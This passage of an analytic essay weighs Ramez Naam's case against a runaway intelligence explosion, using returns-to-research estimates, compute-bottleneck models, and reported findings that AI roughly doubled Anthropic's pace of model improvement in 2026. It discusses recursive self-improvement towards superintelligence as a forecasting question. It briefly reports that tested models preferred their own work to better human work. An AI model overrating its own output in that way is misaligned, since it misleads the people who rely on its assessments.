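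A weaker objection is that organisations are less versatile than people. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes this view to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. But a company can give each task to whichever employee does it best, and Yudkowsky grants that companies get general intelligence from the people in them.

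His more serious objection is that a company can reorganise its staff but can hardly improve their minds, and its reforms often produce more bureaucracy instead. Very few companies have even tried internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. An AI might be able to change its own algorithms, enlarge its own mind instead of adding separate ones, and work with copies that share its goals completely.

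Bostrom agreed with Naam that companies could not take off quickly. He estimated that all efforts to improve organisation raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. At 2%, doubling it would take 35 years. He thought even radical reforms could produce only a slow takeoff because people work on human timescales, but that reason does not apply to software.

Scott Alexander objected to a different use of the comparison in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). The science fiction writer Ted Chiang had argued that Silicon Valley's fears of superintelligent AI really reflected its own runaway capitalism. Alexander agreed that companies and AIs might both pursue a goal while ignoring much of what people value. But he said this similarity was no reason to dismiss the danger from AI, just as the similarity between stars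 and fusion power plants doesn't show that nobody will ever build such a plant.

Naam uses the comparison more reasonably than Chiang does, because he treats companies as evidence about how fast a self-improving system can improve. That evidence can still mislead, because the same kind of process can run at very different speeds. The Sun has been fusing hydrogen for more than four billion years, but a hydrogen bomb releases its energy almost instantly.

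### Civilisation as the example

Naam's best answer to these objections would be to use the whole of science and industry as his example instead of Intel. Civilisation includes Einsteins as well as average physicists, and it regularly solves problems that no individual could, such as making a modern processor from raw materials. It also improves the tools, schools and institutions it uses to make further improvements. Vinding takes the argument in this direction, noting that even a giant company contributes only modestly to the world economy and depends on it completely. The question then becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively.

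Evidence from the past century favours Naam's view. According to Bloom and colleagues, research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but productivity now grows a little over half as fast as it did then. Vinding adds that software engineers may not be the main bottleneck in making better machines. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back.

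Vinding acknowledges that economic growth has sped up greatly in the past. One common explanation is that, for most of history, more food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas about how to produce food. That link has broken in rich countries, where people tend to have fewer children as they get richer, so extra output no longer automatically leads to more researchers. AI could restore the link, because a company can spend extra income on chips to run more AI researchers. The past century is therefore good evidence about a civilisation whose supply of researchers grows by a few percent a year, but much weaker evidence about one that can manufacture AI researchers.

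## Is AI research speeding itself up?

Naam returned to the subject in early 2026, in talks and in a new Substack newsletter. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, he calls himself an optimist and expects AI models to keep improving, with "no wall in sight". But he argues that nobody has built artificial general intelligence (AGI) yet, because current systems lack core abilities people have. He also thinks recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to runaway superintelligence, and that reaching superintelligence at all will probably take new algorithms as well as bigger systems.

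In a March conference talk, which he outlines in *Two Hours of AI Optimism*, Naam says a runaway loop requires each round to produce more intelligence than went into it, and he sees no evidence of this. Intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing adds only the same amount. Data has the same problem, and developers have nearly used up the text on the internet. Money could run short too. The big cloud companies were spending about $650 billion a year, most of it on AI, and AI revenue was only about a tenth of that, so he thought spending might be able to double only once more.

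Most of these are reasons to doubt scaling, and only the first concerns self-improvement. The logarithm describes what developers get from more computers if their methods stay the same, but an AI that found better methods would get more out of the computers it already had.

Naam has kept the core of his 2014 argument. He now writes of a "gradient of increasing difficulty" in improving AI, which developers overcome with cleverer and better-funded efforts. He has dropped the claim that nobody has a reason to build strong AI, and describes companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build it. Neither piece uses Intel as an example or raises the concern that machines might demand higher pay. He also makes a new claim, which outsiders can test, that no AI company has shown it can turn a lead into faster progress. In the year before he wrote, the top place on AI benchmarks changed hands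 14 times among four companies.

Naam promised a fuller article on why self-improvement should hit diminishing returns. Both pieces predate the best evidence on the question, which came out months later, in autumn 2026.

### Measuring the returns to research

Naam's condition for a runaway corresponds to a measurable quantity called returns to research, or r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. In the model where work accumulates, reaching level I takes I^p units of work in total, so doubling the work multiplies I by 2^(1/p), which is 1/p doublings. If an AI's research ability rises in proportion to its efficiency, then r = 1/p.

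If AI does the research on fixed hardware, progress accelerates when r is above 1, and each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, put r between 0.4 (a p of 2.5) and 3.6 (a p of 0.28) in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about 1,500 years at the lowest r and two and a half months at the highest. They take six months at the middle of the range, an r of about 1.2. Forethought gave about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

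The group then simulated what would happen once AI had fully automated AI research, with the computing for experiments held constant. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year or less, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. These results depend heavily on another guess, that automation would immediately make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024. If software and hardware have contributed equally to past progress, making software research six times as fast would produce three years' progress in one, even with r at exactly 1.

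Researchers estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* developed statistical methods for doing this. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubles every nine months, while OpenAI estimated 16 months. If research effort doubles every 27 months, r is 3 using Epoch AI's estimate and 1.7 using OpenAI's. OpenAI found slower progress because it measured the computing needed to reach one fixed level of performance, which leaves out gains that only appear on larger hardware.

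The measure of effort is just as unreliable. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* notes that counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting one company's staff misses what the company learns from outside. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models put a good deal of probability above 1, but their ranges also extend below it. The post recommends experiments as the best way to narrow these ranges. The historical record therefore does not support Naam's confidence that difficulty rules out a takeoff, and it gives his opponents little more support.

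### Whether computing holds research back

Even a good estimate of r might not settle the matter, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. A company that suddenly has ten times as many researchers but the same computers may end up with a long queue of untested ideas.

One way to model this is to multiply the two inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

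(labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

With the same computers, ten times as much labour produces 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times as much produces about 13 times. There is no ceiling on these gains, but the condition for acceleration is stricter. If r comes from years when companies were adding both researchers and computers, it would now have to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8, for progress to accelerate on fixed hardware. A good part of the plausible range for r falls below that threshold.

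The formula also assumes that extra labour can always make up for some missing computing. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 1 in Greenblatt's formula. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits the rate of progress, however much labour is added. With an elasticity of one half and equal weights on the two inputs, even infinitely many researchers using the same amount of computing would only double the rate of progress.

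*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity from ten years of data on four leading AI companies. Labour and computing were good substitutes in the simpler version of the model, but not in a version that allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed to improve the largest models. Which result holds depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

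People who expect fast progress reasonably argue that better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, and that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Sceptics reply that some methods only show their value at full scale, and that other things slow large organisations down too. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding more agents and computing to a problem produces more loss and repetition. It cites the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that the more people understand about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI wrote code so quickly that the people reviewing it became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI could eventually do the reviewing too, but it can't make up for a lack of data centres.

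If superintelligence mainly needs better algorithms, then spending limits and a shortage of chips are weaker obstacles than Naam suggests, because an AI can work on algorithms without building anything. He can't rely equally on the need for better algorithms and the limits on money and chips unless finding those algorithms also takes a great deal of computing.

AI research may well be speeding itself up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as systems get larger, and that better data may account for most software progress. If AI were improving itself on fixed hardware, it would gain less from both kinds of change than the historical figures imply. This would support Naam's doubts about runaway progress, but it would also make scaling more important than he thinks. He might instead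 argue that AI can't yet make the breakthroughs that are missing, but that depends on what AI can do as a researcher.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use.

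The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

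The estimate depends on how the scores are analysed. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure or the reasoning behind it. The finding may still be right, but for now readers have to trust METR's judgement on the point that matters most to Naam's argument.

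The result still surprised people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up that year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much harder to see in released models alone, because some of the strongest evidence comes from models Anthropic was using internally.

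Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Overall progress combines better algorithms with more training compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and computing matter equally in research, the labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times. Needing ten times the research labour to double progress fits Naam's view that improvements get harder. But AI could apparently supply that tenfold increase within a year or so, which no company could do by hiring.

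Tadepalli questions how much of the speed-up is due to AI. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a sensible company will also give them several times as much computing for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, which is separate from the computing used for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, 55% of the AI-related speed-up then comes from labour and 45% from research computing, so AI's own share falls from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers the extra computing from the company's incentives rather than from its records, and the split changes if extra chips get more expensive as the company uses more of them. The argument still matters for a takeoff, because if each gain in research ability needs a matching increase in experiments, the supply of chips limits how fast AI can speed up its own research.

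Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis as well. A year is also too short to test Naam's argument about money, since companies can keep buying chips for longer than that before investors lose patience.

### What AI contributes to the research

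Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so it may be too high. It also doesn't measure how fast the work goes. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, the total would be only about 1.35 times as fast as before. Most of any larger speed-up must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

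Directing research includes deciding what to try next. A researcher who learns as much from one experiment as others learn from two can make the same progress with about half the computing. If AI can learn to choose experiments that well, even for the largest training runs, labour can replace computing more easily than sceptics think.

Epoch AI's tests on its own office work suggest that models still lack some of this judgement. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models scored 65% in October. By November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee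 on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

These results are compatible with METR's because much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, while a model gets no clear signal that its research plan is dull. An earlier acceleration may have followed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that several measures of progress sped up around 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. It also noted that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

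This pattern leaves Naam a plausible defence. If progress towards superintelligence depends on original ideas, and AI mostly speeds up work with checkable results, the loop could run quickly for a while and then stall. METR's interviews partly support this, as they found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". But much algorithmic research does have checkable results, because researchers can test whether a new training method makes a model better for the same amount of computing. A company may also not need an AI with original ideas if the AI can test all of its staff's ideas much faster.

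### One doubling of the pace

Intel's pace of progress stayed roughly constant, while Anthropic's has roughly doubled, probably with AI as a major cause. Naam can therefore no longer rest his second argument on the assumption that self-improvement will leave the pace unchanged. His claim that no company had turned a lead into faster progress also looks weaker, although he could still point to the lower figure for all developers.

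Two years of progress in one year fits a soft takeoff and is still very far from a hard one. People were still leading most of the work.

The doubling is also consistent with very different futures. If the pace stays at twice the old one, ten years' worth of earlier progress will take five years. If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of progress, those ten years' worth will take just under two years, and the last fifth will take about three weeks. The two paths look identical after one year. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, so even a second doubling would not show how far the process will go.

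A third possibility is that the pace rises and then falls back. AI assistance can speed up research a lot even if r is below 1, but progress then gradually slows as the problems get harder. Cotra notes that the number of human researchers is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to keep making them more productive to maintain the new pace. If computing hasn't started growing much faster by late 2027, a pace still twice the old one would mean that AI's contribution had grown enough to offset the rising difficulty, and a pace four times the old one would mean that it had grown more than enough.
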